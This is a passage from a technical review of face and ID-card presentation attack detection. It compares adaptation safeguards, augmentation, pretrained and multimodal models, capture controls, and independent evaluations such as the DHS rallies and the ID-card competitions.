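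At a bank that receives 10,000 selfies a day, this would take thousands of submissions. But if the bank adapts separately to each phone model, ten submissions would be enough for a model that only 40 honest customers use each day. These figures are calculated, not drawn from an observed attack, and there is little public evidence on how often fraudsters try it.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to delay updates until better labels are available. A bank could wait some weeks for customers to report stolen identities and for staff to review doubtful cases before training on the images. The detector would keep making the old errors in the meantime, and undetected fraud would still be labelled honest.

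A second safeguard limits each update. Hsu and colleagues first make a provisional update on one batch of images and then compare the loss on the next batch before and after it. If the loss falls by 0.02, the real update gets a weight of about 0.02, and if the loss rises by 0.02, the weight is practically zero. This weighting lowered the HTER on one collection from 12.1% to 8.6%. But the next batch also has pseudo-labels, so an error that the detector makes consistently would pass the check. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes another approach, which takes the labels from a second copy of the model that changes more slowly, so a single bad batch affects them less.

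A fixed set of labelled images that the model never trains on gives an independent check of each update. For example, if the set includes 300 staged attacks and the detector normally misses 15 (5%), the bank could restore the previous version whenever an updated detector misses 22 or more. This rule would catch a doubling of APCER about 95% of the time and reject about 5% of harmless updates. The set should cover the old settings as well as the new one. In the identity-card trial, a check on Argentine cards alone would have shown great success but missed the rise in errors on Spanish and Chilean cards. A fixed set also becomes outdated, because it contains no attacks invented after its creation.

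The method of Zhang, Gu and colleagues restores an earlier version of the model (rollback) or skips a round when the predictions drift sharply or their confidence collapses. It detects these problems without using any labels. It also skips a round if it finds no reliable images in one of the classes. They do not report results without these checks, so it is unknown how much the checks contribute to the stable results.

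### Target labels in the tuning

Several of these results depend on target labels in ways that a bank could not copy. Hsu and colleagues chose how many predictions to average per image by comparing scores on one of their test collections. They also set the threshold with Youden's index, which selects the point where the sum of BPCER and APCER is lowest. If developers calculate the index on the test images, the HTER is by definition the lowest that any threshold could give. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calculates it on a validation split instead. Its detector uses no target images and averages an HTER of 9.1% on the four face collections, but differences in such rules make this hard to compare with the 3.4% of Li and colleagues.

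The clearest evidence of the size of the problem comes from methods without target images. Li and colleagues compare the average HTER from a single checkpoint with the average over the last ten evaluations in training:

| Method | Single checkpoint | Last ten evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| SA-FAS | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| SSDG-R | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| PatchNet | 10.9% | 28.9% |
| SSAN-R | 9.8% | 27.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 3.4% | 5.3% |

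All five single checkpoints are better than the later average. Some would probably have been worse if developers had picked them without looking at the test scores, which suggests that the scores influenced the choice. For the detector of Li and colleagues, the difference is 1.9 points, almost four times the 0.5 points gained by adaptation with 20 labelled images. Li and colleagues do not report whether adaptation gains as much when it starts from a typical late checkpoint.

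There are too few comparisons of this kind to say how often published gains from adaptation would persist on images that weren't used for tuning. The gains from self-training reported by Zhang, Gu and colleagues look more reliable than most because they are large, were achieved with the same settings on all five benchmarks, and persist on separate images. In the identity-card trial, Rocamora and colleagues used different people for training, validation and testing, so the improvement for the added country is also unlikely to come from tuning on the test images. But they used five of the ten labelled identities per country only for validation, so a company repeating the procedure has to collect ten per country, twice the headline figure.

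## Trials of augmentation, broader training data and pretrained models

A company often has to launch a detector before it has any images from its customers' phones. It can try to make the detector robust by altering the training images, adding images from more sources, or starting from a network already trained on millions of images. It can also control how customers take their photos.

### What augmentation imitates

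Augmentation randomly alters training images, so the network trains on more varied images than the developer photographed. Changing brightness, contrast and colour simulates different lighting and cameras. Blur simulates cheap lenses, noise simulates dim rooms, and JPEG compression simulates the effect of upload software.

Augmentation often imitates only mild changes in lighting. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) vary brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 15% in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. By comparison, the room in Howard and colleagues' low-light test had at most a thirtieth of the office light. Changing an image's brightness also doesn't reproduce the longer exposure and noise removal that a phone uses in the dark.

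Other software simulates the attack itself by adding halftone dots, moiré or screen reflections to a picture. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) applies FAS-Aug, a set of physics-based simulations, to each training image with a probability of 20%. The label has to match the simulation. If a developer adds moiré to a genuine selfie and keeps the label "bona fide", the network learns to ignore moiré.

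Augmentation can also erase the trace that the network should learn. Strong blur, for example, can remove moiré almost completely. The blurred picture still has the label "attack", so the network has to learn to predict that label from something else, such as the background of the room. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, which used photos of everyday objects, adding strong alterations to milder ones lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

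An ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method and repeats the test, shows how much depends on preserving the trace. Ibrahim and colleagues alter the network's internal features instead of the pixels. During training, they mix the mean μ of an image's features with the mean μ_t of another image's features,

μ_mix = λμ + (1 − λ)μ_t

and they treat the standard deviation in the same way. These statistics partly reflect light and camera, so the mixture resembles the same face in another setting. But they can also reflect the attack. Suppose a feature averages 4 for attacks and 0 for honest images, and λ is 0.5. An attack mixed with an honest image gets a mean of 2, and so does an honest image mixed with an attack, so the feature no longer separates them.

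Without image mixing, the half total error rate (HTER) averaged 13.3% on the four standard face collections. Mixing any two images did not help (13.4%), but mixing only images of the same class lowered the error to 9.1%.

### Self-blended images

Self-blended images are training examples for detectors of pasted faces. Shiohara and Yamasaki introduced them in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022). The software makes each one from a single genuine photo:

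1. It makes two copies, a and b, and changes one slightly, for example in colour, sharpness or position.
2. It draws a mask m over the face, with a value of 1 inside, 0 outside and a soft edge between them.
3. It combines the copies as x = m · a + (1 − m) · b and labels the result as fake.

The result shows the same person, but with a faint mismatch between the face and its surroundings, as in a real face swap.

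In an ordinary collection, the fakes may show different people from the genuine photos, or come from different cameras or compression software, and a network can learn those differences instead of signs of forgery. A self-blended fake has the same person, phone and background as its genuine counterpart. If the developer also compresses both in the same way, they differ only in the mismatch introduced by blending.

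The method doesn't require any real forgeries, but it teaches the network to detect only the seam left by blending, which a face generated as a whole picture may not have. In the Sumsub benchmark, SBI, which was trained this way, did best of the six detectors on unaltered face swaps but failed on small ones, probably because shrinking removed the faint mismatches. The six detectors also use different networks, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of self-blending.

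### Broader training data

Real images from more settings are the obvious alternative to simulated ones, but a larger collection is not always a better one. Lorenz and colleagues trained the same detectors on different face collections. OULU-NPU supplied 24,000 training frames from six phones, and CASIA supplied 3,600. Yet the detectors trained on CASIA made fewer errors on both of the remaining collections:

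| Detector | Trained on | HTER on MSU | HTER on Replay-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B | OULU-NPU | 48.5% | 40.4% |
| InternViT-6B | CASIA | 28.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepPixBiS | OULU-NPU | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| DeepPixBiS | CASIA | 33.7% | 30.7% |

CASIA's warped (bent) and cut prints may have taught the detectors more than OULU-NPU's additional phones, though the collections differ in many other ways.

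Results for morph detection are similar. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026) compares detectors trained on FFHQ, a collection of varied portraits from the photo site Flickr, with detectors trained on FRGC, a collection from one university. For DINOv2-giant, a large pretrained network, the error on the FERET portraits was 1.5% after training on FFHQ and 33.4% after training on FRGC. But on the FRLL portraits, it was 0.5% after training on FFHQ and zero after training on FRGC. A developer who doesn't know what images the detector will be used on therefore cannot tell in advance which collection will work better.

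Generated faces avoid the privacy problems of real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their detector only on SynthASpoof, a collection made with generated faces. The detector's HTER averaged 21.4% on the four real collections, compared with 9.1% after training on three real collections. On Replay-Attack, however, training on generated faces gave a lower HTER, 9.1% compared with 17.3%.

### SSDG

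Domain generalisation tries to find features that work across several labelled collections. *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SSDG, which treats live faces and attacks differently. Live faces differ between collections mainly in the people and the capture setting. Attacks also differ in paper, printer and screen, so a network that has to represent all attacks alike may discard useful detail.

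SSDG combines three objectives. An ordinary classifier learns to separate attacks from bona fide images. A second classifier, which receives only bona fide images, learns to identify the collection each image came from, and the network learns to prevent this, as in the adversarial method described in the previous section.

The third objective arranges the features in groups. With three source collections there are four groups, one for all bona fide images and one for the attacks from each collection. For an image a, another image p from its group and an image n from a different group, the loss is

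L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m)

where m is a margin. Suppose a and p are honest selfies from two collections with a squared distance of 0.5, n is an attack at 0.7, and m is 0.4. The loss is then 0.2, and training moves the two selfies together or the attack away. The loss does not require attacks from different collections to be close to each other.

Matching only the bona fide images also avoids the problem of unequal attack shares, because whether a collection has 20% or 80% attacks doesn't change how its bona fide images look. But SSDG can match only the settings in its training data, so a new phone may produce bona fide selfies that fall outside the common group.

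SSDG-R had an average HTER of 11.3% on the four face collections, compared with 23.1% for MADDG, an earlier method that aligns both classes. Part of the difference probably comes from SSDG-R's stronger network.

### Meta-learning and the DomainBed finding

Meta-learning simulates the move to a new setting during training. In each round, the training procedure holds out one source collection, provisionally updates the network on the others, and measures its error on the held-out one. The actual update then favours weights from which a provisional update lowers the error on both the held-out collection and the others. RFM, a meta-learning method for faces, has an average HTER of 17.0% in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues.

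*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled sources. It introduced DomainBed, a test with seven image collections, and gave every method the same opportunities for tuning. Ordinary training did about as well as the best specialised method. None of the collections concerns fraud.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison for fraud detectors. They adapted DINOv3, a pretrained network, with a plain linear classifier and the usual loss, and compared it with their full method, which adds feature mixing and two further objectives:

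| Tested on | Plain adaptation, HTER | Full method, HTER |
|---|---|---|
| MSU | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| CASIA | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| Replay-Attack | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| OULU-NPU | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Average | 10.9% | 9.1% |

The full method's average HTER is 1.8 points lower than the plain version's, but its average AUC is also lower, at 0.944 against 0.948. The plain version's average HTER is lower than SSDG-R's and RFM's, though it starts from a newer network than they do.

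The ablations by Ibrahim and colleagues are another reason for caution. Removing or changing single parts of the full method raised the HTER to between 12.1% and 14.0%, worse than the plain version. If each part helped by itself, removing one should leave some of the gain, so the final settings may fit these four collections unusually well. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, SSDG-R's results also depended heavily on the choice of checkpoint.

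These results are consistent with the DomainBed finding but do not confirm it for fraud detectors, because the methods were not all tested with the same network and the same amount of tuning.

### Pretrained image models

DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures to produce matching features for different views of the same picture. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. These collections contain far more cameras and rooms than any fraud dataset, so the features may be less tied to a particular camera or room. Training only a small classifier on top of these features also gives the detector fewer chances to learn shortcuts. But captions seldom mention sensor noise or halftone, so pretraining on them may discard the details that reveal an attack.

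Lorenz and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining. They froze 24 networks, trained only one linear layer on each, and used one face collection at a time for training. They set the threshold on development images and kept it for the test. Two specialised detectors, which they trained in full, served as a comparison:

| Detector | Trainable weights | HTER, same collection | HTER, other collections |
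|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, frozen | 800 | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| InternViT-6B, frozen | 3,200 | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| FSFM-FAS | 86 million | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| DINOv3-giant, frozen | 1,300 | 5.7% | 41.8% |
| DeepPixBiS | 3 million | 3.4% | 43.1% |

CLIP ViT-B/32 needs about as much computation per image as DeepPixBiS and had an HTER 11.5 points lower on unfamiliar collections, but its HTER of 32% is still far too high for a bank. InternViT-6B had by far the lowest error on familiar images, but that is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Larger models didn't necessarily transfer better, since two larger versions of CLIP had HTERs of 34.0% and 38.7%. For morphs, however, the middle-sized CLIP ViT-L/14 did best.

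Results improve when developers use more source data and adapt the network itself. Ibrahim and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, W′ = W + BA. For a matrix of 768 by 768, this means training about 12,000 weights instead of 590,000. Together, the two studies give these average HTERs on unfamiliar collections:

| | DINOv2, base size | DINOv3, base size |
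|---|---|---|
| One source collection, frozen | 42.9% | 41.1% |
| Three source collections, frozen | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Three source collections, LoRA | 13.1% | 10.9% |

The first row comes from Lorenz and colleagues and the other two from Ibrahim and colleagues. The two studies used different augmentation and threshold rules, so the effect of extra sources is only approximate. The effect of LoRA is clearer because the two rows being compared come from the same study. DINOv3 was slightly worse than DINOv2 when frozen but better after adaptation, so a quick test of frozen networks can lead to choosing the wrong one.

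The kind of pretraining also matters. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, a version of DINOv2 averaged an AUC of 0.963 on the four collections, while ConvNeXt, a network trained with category labels, averaged 0.902. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.963 would still mean a BPCER of about 42% at an APCER of 1%.

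A change of phone alone seems much easier to handle. On the OULU-NPU protocol that leaves out one phone at a time, the full method of Ibrahim and colleagues had an average APCER of 0.3% and no false alarms. Its error rates are far higher when it is tested on a collection it was not trained on, so good results with these six phones are weak evidence of how it would perform in a completely new setting.

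### Text prompts

CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same feature space. A detector can therefore compare a selfie with two sentences, such as "this is a real face" and "this is a spoof face", and choose the closer one. FLIP fine-tunes CLIP to make this comparison.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, trained FLIP and four other detectors on CelebA-Spoof, a large face collection, and tested them on eleven other collections. FLIP's published HTER of 81% and AUC of 0.74 on one of these, Rose-Youtu, cannot both be right, because a detector with an HTER of 81% at any threshold cannot have an AUC above 0.39. Over the other ten collections, FLIP's HTER averaged 18.1%, compared with 21.8% for ViT-L, a large image network without text. FLIP was better on OULU-NPU (20.6% against 29.4%) and worse on Replay-Attack (25.7% against 16.6%).

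In *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason for the limits of text. Sentences describe categories well, but irregular reflections and slight changes in texture are hard to put into words. They propose learning prompts directly from image features instead.

### Models that give reasons

Multimodal language models accept a picture and write an explanation before their verdict. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, compared one with ordinary networks trained on the same pictures, about 14,000 from CelebA-Spoof. The language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also learned from written explanations. In a further stage, a larger model rewarded explanations that matched the picture. The HTERs were:

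| Detector | CelebA-Spoof (familiar) | LCC-FASD (new) | MSU (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 48.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 9.8% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen with explanations | 3.3% | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen with rewarded explanations, mean of three runs | 3.4% | 27.7% | 41.3% |

The language model made about a third as many errors as CLIP on familiar images, but it had almost no advantage on new ones. The reward for matching explanations helped by 1 to 2 points. On MSU, a run without it had an HTER of 42.9%, and the three runs with it had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so its contribution is uncertain.

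A fluent explanation can also be wrong. Yu and Yu show a genuine selfie that the model rejected with an explanation describing supposed glare on the forehead and spectacles as typical of a screen. Staff may trust a rejection more when it comes with such an explanation than when it comes with only a score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave their model traditional tools for inspecting the picture, which enlarge a region or display its texture, edges or regular patterns. Over the ten collections with consistent figures, the model's HTER averaged 7.9%, compared with 11.9% for I-FAS, an earlier multimodal detector. Its average over all eleven collections was 10.6% with only the enlargement tool and 7.5% with all the tools, so most of its lead over I-FAS seems to come from the tools. But the model was also trained on about 16,000 annotated examples, written with the help of another large model.

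Absolute figures from different studies are hard to compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an HTER of 5.7% on MSU, while Yu and Yu report about 41%, although both groups trained on CelebA-Spoof. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate HTER from a numerical score, whereas Yu and Yu train their model to output a verdict. The studies also differ in training data and image preparation.

In *Exploring Task-Solving Paradigm for Generalized Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing via Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for correct verdicts and tested it on many unfamiliar kinds of attack. It rejected only 0.9% to 7.9% of genuine faces (BPCER) but accepted 13% to 27% of attacks (APCER), down from 55% to 60% before the training. The detector uses the model's written answer instead of a score, so a bank has no threshold it can adjust to catch more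 attacks.

The same trial shows that a good pretrained detector can do much worse when the attacks change. FoundPAD, which adapts CLIP with LoRA, has an average HTER of 10.6% when trained on three of the four standard collections and tested on the fourth. When trained on one collection and tested on many new kinds of attack, it had HTERs of 14% to 48%.

Explanations also take a lot of computation. A language model needs roughly two calculations per weight for each piece of a word it writes. With 7 billion weights and 300 pieces, that is about 4,200 billion calculations, nearly 500 times the 8.7 billion that CLIP ViT-B/32 needs for a picture. A bank could reduce the computation by sending the language model only the images that the first detector classifies with low confidence, but attacks that the detector confidently accepts would never reach the language model.

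### Identity cards

Pretrained models also look promising for identity cards, although the evidence is thinner. *Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?* tests DINOv2 and CLIP. Das and colleagues report that the study reached an EER of 4.33% without task-specific training, and 8.25% when the researchers combined DINOv2's scores with those of a conventional network. The two figures appear to come from different tests, so they do not show that combining the scores increased the error.

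Das and colleagues also describe a DINOv2 detector that was trained on small anonymised pieces of Spanish cards and had an EER of 0% on DLC-2021, a collection not used in its training. Training on such pieces could ease the privacy problem, because developers would not need to share whole cards. The training data included no cards from other countries and no digital edits.

General multimodal models did much worse, with EERs above 45% on identity documents without training for the task, according to Das and colleagues. *Multimodal Models Meet Presentation Attack Detection on ID Documents* (Villanueva, Espin and Tapia, 2026) studies whether such models improve when given the document's type, issuer and date as text.

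DINOv2 features also performed better in the receipt test described earlier, but none of these results gives the BPCER of a live system at a threshold set in advance.

### Controlling the capture

A company can also leave the model unchanged and make customers' photos more like the training images. An app can show an outline for the face, prompt the customer to add light, measure sharpness and glare, and prompt for another photo if the result is poor.

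The clearest trial of this idea comes from industry, not fraud detection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, trained three models in a laboratory to find bent forks in a goods lift. At a warehouse, they placed the camera to give a view similar to the laboratory's and took each picture when a fork reached a fixed position. The models had scored between 94.9% and 96.1% in the laboratory, but at the warehouse they raised false alarms on 6.6%, 36.6% and 96.8% of the images. A controlled view therefore did not make up for a poor choice of model. The test did not compare this setup with an uncontrolled camera, and it apparently included no real defects. At a second warehouse, cables prevented the team from mounting the camera as needed.

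Some customers face a similar obstacle. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 honest customers take their selfies in the dark. With the BPCERs that the mixed model of Howard and colleagues gives for a typical system, 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in low light, 180 customers fail the check. Now the app refuses dark pictures. Of the 1,000 customers, 700 find a brighter place and 300 give up:

| | Without the light check | With the light check |
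|---|---|---|
| Pictures that reach the detector | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 136 |
| BPCER | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Honest customers who give up | 0 | 300 |
| Honest customers who do not get through | 180 | 436 |

BPCER falls even though more than twice as many honest people fail to open an account. In this example, the light check helps only if 40 or fewer of the 1,000 people give up. People with old phones, poor lighting at home or unsteady hands are probably more likely to give up. A bank therefore has to count abandoned attempts as well as false alarms.

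Retakes have a similar drawback. If BPCER is 5% and errors are independent, only about 0.01% of honest customers fail three times in a row. But if the detector always flags the phones of 4% of customers, those customers will fail all three attempts. An attacker also gets three attempts, and with an APCER of 10% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. Advice such as "avoid glare" also helps attackers hide screen reflections.

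### Comparison of the remedies

The gains below come from different tests, so they indicate only a rough size.

| Remedy | Data needed | Gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of light, blur and compression | Existing training images | Not isolated for fraud; strong changes cost 1.3 points of accuracy on object photos | Erases the trace, or differs from real captures |
| Simulated prints and screens | Existing images and a simulation | Not isolated | Simulation may not match new materials |
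| Feature mixing within a class | Existing labelled images | HTER from 13.3% to 9.1% | Very sensitive to settings |
| Self-blended images | Genuine faces only | Highest AUC of six detectors on unaltered swaps, not isolated | Small images; fakes without a seam |
| More source collections | Labelled images from several settings | HTER from about 42% to 24%, across two studies | A larger collection can be a worse source |
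| SSDG | Several labelled collections | HTER of 11.3% against 23.1% for MADDG, with a different network | New settings outside the sources; unstable training |
| Meta-learning | Several labelled collections | HTER of 17.0% against 23.1% for MADDG, not isolated | Rehearses only differences between the sources |
| Pretrained network with LoRA | Labelled images and a public network | HTER from about 24% to 12% compared with the frozen network | New kinds of attack |
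| CLIP with text prompts | Labelled images and short sentences | HTER of 18.1% against 21.8% for a network without text | Fine traces are hard to describe |
| Multimodal model with reasons | Labelled images, often written explanations | Almost none over CLIP on new images; about 3 points from visual tools | High cost and invented evidence |
| Control of the capture | No new training images | Not isolated | Excludes honest customers |

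## Independent tests on undisclosed images

Most of the trials described so far used public collections of images, which vendors can train on. Howard and colleagues note that a system does better on its own training data than on unseen images from real use. Independent laboratories therefore run the vendor's software themselves, on images that developers have never had access to.

*Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) describes some contests that gave teams the test images without labels, so a team could inspect the images or adapt its detector to them by self-training. When the images are hidden, teams also have to set their thresholds without them. In the LivDet-Face contest of 2021, a team from the Fraunhofer research institute IGD tuned its threshold on a small set of images from another collection.

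### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test runs every system on the same stored images. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but Howard and colleagues warn that it may miss the variety of phones, light and user behaviour in real use. In a scenario test, volunteers go through a simulated identity check and produce new images. An operational test takes place in the real application. Scenario and operational tests cost more and are harder to repeat.

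Howard and colleagues classify a 2024 study of commercial identity checks as an operational test. It covered five systems and 3,991 people, according to Digital Government Hub. The study tested whether the systems treated demographic groups equally, and found that two did and two did not. Such a test includes a realistic mix of phones and rooms, but nobody controls the mix, so it is hard to tell whether a particular phone or light caused an error.

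### ISO/IEC 30107-3

The usual reference for such tests is the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to Das and colleagues, the field takes its definitions of APCER and BPCER from this standard. According to *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025), testers apply these definitions by fixing a threshold in advance and reporting a separate APCER for each kind of artefact, such as glossy prints, together with the BPCER at the same threshold.

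Neither definition includes the light or the camera. One laboratory could photograph 500 volunteers beside a window with the newest iPhone, and another could photograph them in a dim corridor with five cheap phones. Both could correctly report a BPCER, but a bank could learn little from the first figure about customers in dim corridors. The bank needs to know the phones, the light and the capture procedure to interpret either figure.

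### The 2024 demonstration

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. The trade news article *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, from Biometric Update, describes the part on faces. For this part, 661 volunteers took selfies on iPhones and Android phones that the vendors had chosen. DHS ran a technology test on fifteen passive systems, which judge a finished picture or video, and a scenario test on six active systems, which ask the user to do something.

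DHS told vendors to aim for a BPCER of 1% and set a limit of 3% for both BPCER and APCER. When a system did not respond, DHS counted an error if the user was honest but not if the user was an attacker, because the attacker did not get in.

Nine of the 15 passive systems met the BPCER limit, but none of the six active ones did, with BPCERs ranging from 3.5% to 58.6%. Howard and colleagues point out that the active systems were tested with live users, whereas the passive ones received well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision. The results therefore do not show that passive systems are better for honest customers.

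Two passive and two active systems stopped every attack. DHS sorted the attacks into three classes by sophistication. The passive systems met the APCER limit in only 21 of the 45 combinations of system and class.

The phone model significantly affected both BPCER and APCER, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Honest customers use the phone they own, but an attacker can choose one, so the APCER on the worst phone is more informative than the average across phones. If a system's APCER is 0% on one phone, 1% on a second and 8% on a third, the average is 3%, but an attacker who knows about the third phone succeeds 8% of the time.

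DHS did not name the vendors, but some have identified themselves. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's passive system caught every attack and met the BPCER limit on both Android phones. Vendors with poor results have little reason to come forward, so a bank whose vendor stays silent can't tell whether the vendor failed or never took part.

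In the part on documents, 12 systems checked 1,000 genuine US identity cards and 1,000 fake ones. Their performance depended on the phone and the issuing state. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and Biometric Update reports that the US digital identity guidelines (NIST 800-63-4) include this recommendation.

### The 2025 rally

DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025, and the face results came out in 2026. For each measure it set a threshold and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these counts:

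| | 12 passive systems | 6 active systems |
|---|---|---|
| Met at least the BPCER threshold | 8 | 2 |
| Met at least the APCER threshold | 1 | 3 |

Paravision's system was the only passive one to meet the APCER limit, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Only two of the other 11 came close on APCER. Some of those 11 may have used a decision threshold chosen to avoid rejecting honest customers, and a stricter one would have caught more attacks. The counts do not show how many could have met both limits at some threshold.

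Among the active systems, Idemia's met every limit, with a BPCER of 4.8% and an APCER of 3.3%. Both rates are above the 3% limits used in 2024, so comparing the number of passes in the two years does not measure progress. Another active system stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% BPCER limit by one percentage point.

Paravision's chief product officer said the results disproved the view that passive systems are weaker. The rally supports this claim only weakly, because the passive systems again analyzed images collected beforehand, while the active ones had to guide real users through the whole capture.

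The document systems did worse when tested on cards from Maryland and California and on false documents supplied through a DHS forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems rejected too many genuine documents and five accepted too many false ones. The system labelled DVS 5 rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. DVS 4 rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of false ones, so a false document was more likely to pass than a genuine one.

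Biometric Update reports figures in which DVS 6 met every threshold, including the stricter goal for false documents, yet it concludes that none of the seven systems was robust. The figures give only one overall result per system, so they do not show whether DVS 6 would do as well with other phones, in poor light or on cards from the other 48 states.

### The identity-card competitions

Researchers from two German institutes and the vendor Facephi have run two competitions on detecting false identity cards. The best entry in 2024 had an EER of 21.87%. In 2025 Tapia and colleagues ran two tracks, and the winners had EERs of 11.44% (11.34% in the detailed results) and 6.36%. Das and colleagues cite no later edition in their July 2026 survey.

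The winner's equal error rate (EER) fell from 21.87% in 2024 to 6.36% in 2025. Both years used the same 23,851 undisclosed images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico, so the test did not become easier. But technical progress was smaller than this drop suggests, because the organisers' own baseline systems had already beaten every entry in 2024. When the organisers reused those set-ups in 2025, the best one had an EER of 6.07%, slightly lower than the winner's.

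The winner, a team from the company Incode, came first because the ranking uses a different score:

0.2 × BPCER at 10% APCER + 0.3 × BPCER at 5% APCER + 0.5 × BPCER at 1% APCER

Incode's weighted average is 0.2 × 2.56% + 0.3 × 9.08% + 0.5 × 23.04% = 14.76%, against 14.80% for the baseline. Although Incode's was the best entry, it was still far from practical use at a strict threshold, where stopping 99% of attacks would mean rejecting 23% of genuine cards. The Track 1 winner, a team called Dragons, would have rejected 61%.

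Track 1 fixed the training images. Every team received the same 12,000 pictures of invented identity cards, including 3,000 of cards printed on plastic that served as the bona fide class. Track 2 allowed any training images, public or private. Neither track fixed the network design. The EERs were:

| | Track 1, shared training images | Track 2, any training images |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 11.3% (Dragons) | 6.4% (Incode) |
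| Organisers' baselines | 16.5% | 6.1%, 7.1% and 8.9% |
| Idiap | 14.1% | 31.9% |
| IDVC | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| PADINO-v2 | 33.0% | 45.6% |

Track 1 teams used the same images, and their EERs ranged from 11% to 36%, so the choice of method clearly matters. The two best teams adapted CLIP with LoRA. But CLIP was pretrained on other images, so the track did not hold all the training data constant.

The lower winning figure in Track 2 may have causes other than the freedom to use more data. Different teams won the two tracks, and Incode also used a different method, with separate networks for screens, paper copies and altered documents. All three teams that entered both tracks did worse in Track 2.

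One reason may be a difference in the labels. In the Track 1 figures, 8,000 of the test images are bona fide and 5,969 are prints, compared with 5,000 and 8,969 in the Track 2 figures. The 3,000 images that change class are probably photos of plastic cards, which are labelled genuine in Track 1 and forged in Track 2. Idiap used a similar CLIP model in both tracks and added its own images to the shared ones for Track 2. If that model had learned to accept plastic cards, it could have missed up to 3,000 of the 18,851 attacks, or 16%. The EERs of the two tracks are therefore not directly comparable.

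The three baselines in Track 2 give better evidence about the effect of training data, because they use the same network. All three were trained on the same 64,933 private bona fide images, but with different attack images. The EER was 6.1% with about 203,000 private attack images, 7.1% with about 56,000 public ones, and 8.9% with both sets. The amount of attack data thus made little difference, and adding the public images to the private ones slightly increased the error.

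By contrast, the team InvestigAI trained on about 136,000 images from public collections and had an EER of 34.6%. The second baseline did far better with only about 120,000. This supports the organisers' conclusion that the bona fide images are especially important, although the two systems also used different networks. The organisers built the baselines and the test set, so their private training images may resemble the test images more than other teams' images did.

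Grote and colleagues tested a baseline from the competition that had been trained with photos of mock cards as its bona fide examples. It flagged 2% of the competition's mock cards as attacks, but 99% of those in DLC-2021, another collection. A low error rate on one set of mock cards is therefore little evidence of how a detector will treat another set, let alone real cards.

The test images vary in light, resolution and compression, but the organisers report results only by kind of attack and by country. Cards from Panama were the hardest in both tracks. The organisers attribute the Track 1 result to the lack of Panamanian cards in the shared training data. They give no separate error rates for dark and well-lit photos, so the competition does not measure robustness to light.

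The competition also shows a limit of sequestered data. Teams could still select a model by its test score without seeing the test images, because they could submit several models and the platform returned a score for each. The seven Track 2 teams made 49 submissions, and only each team's best counts.

Another contest, the DeepID Challenge of 2025, covers digital edits to documents. Das and colleagues report that it gives extra weight to results on 20,000 private images of real documents. Its main measure is the F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. The share of correct alarms depends on the proportion of attacks among the test images, so an F1-score cannot be converted into a BPCER or compared with the EERs above.

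### The NIST evaluation of 2023

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran the largest test of face systems on undisclosed data, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on archived photos and videos. The test covered only passive software.

Ngan and colleagues found that several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, replayed pictures and flexible silicone masks well. Some other kinds of attack caused high error rates for every algorithm. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved performance.

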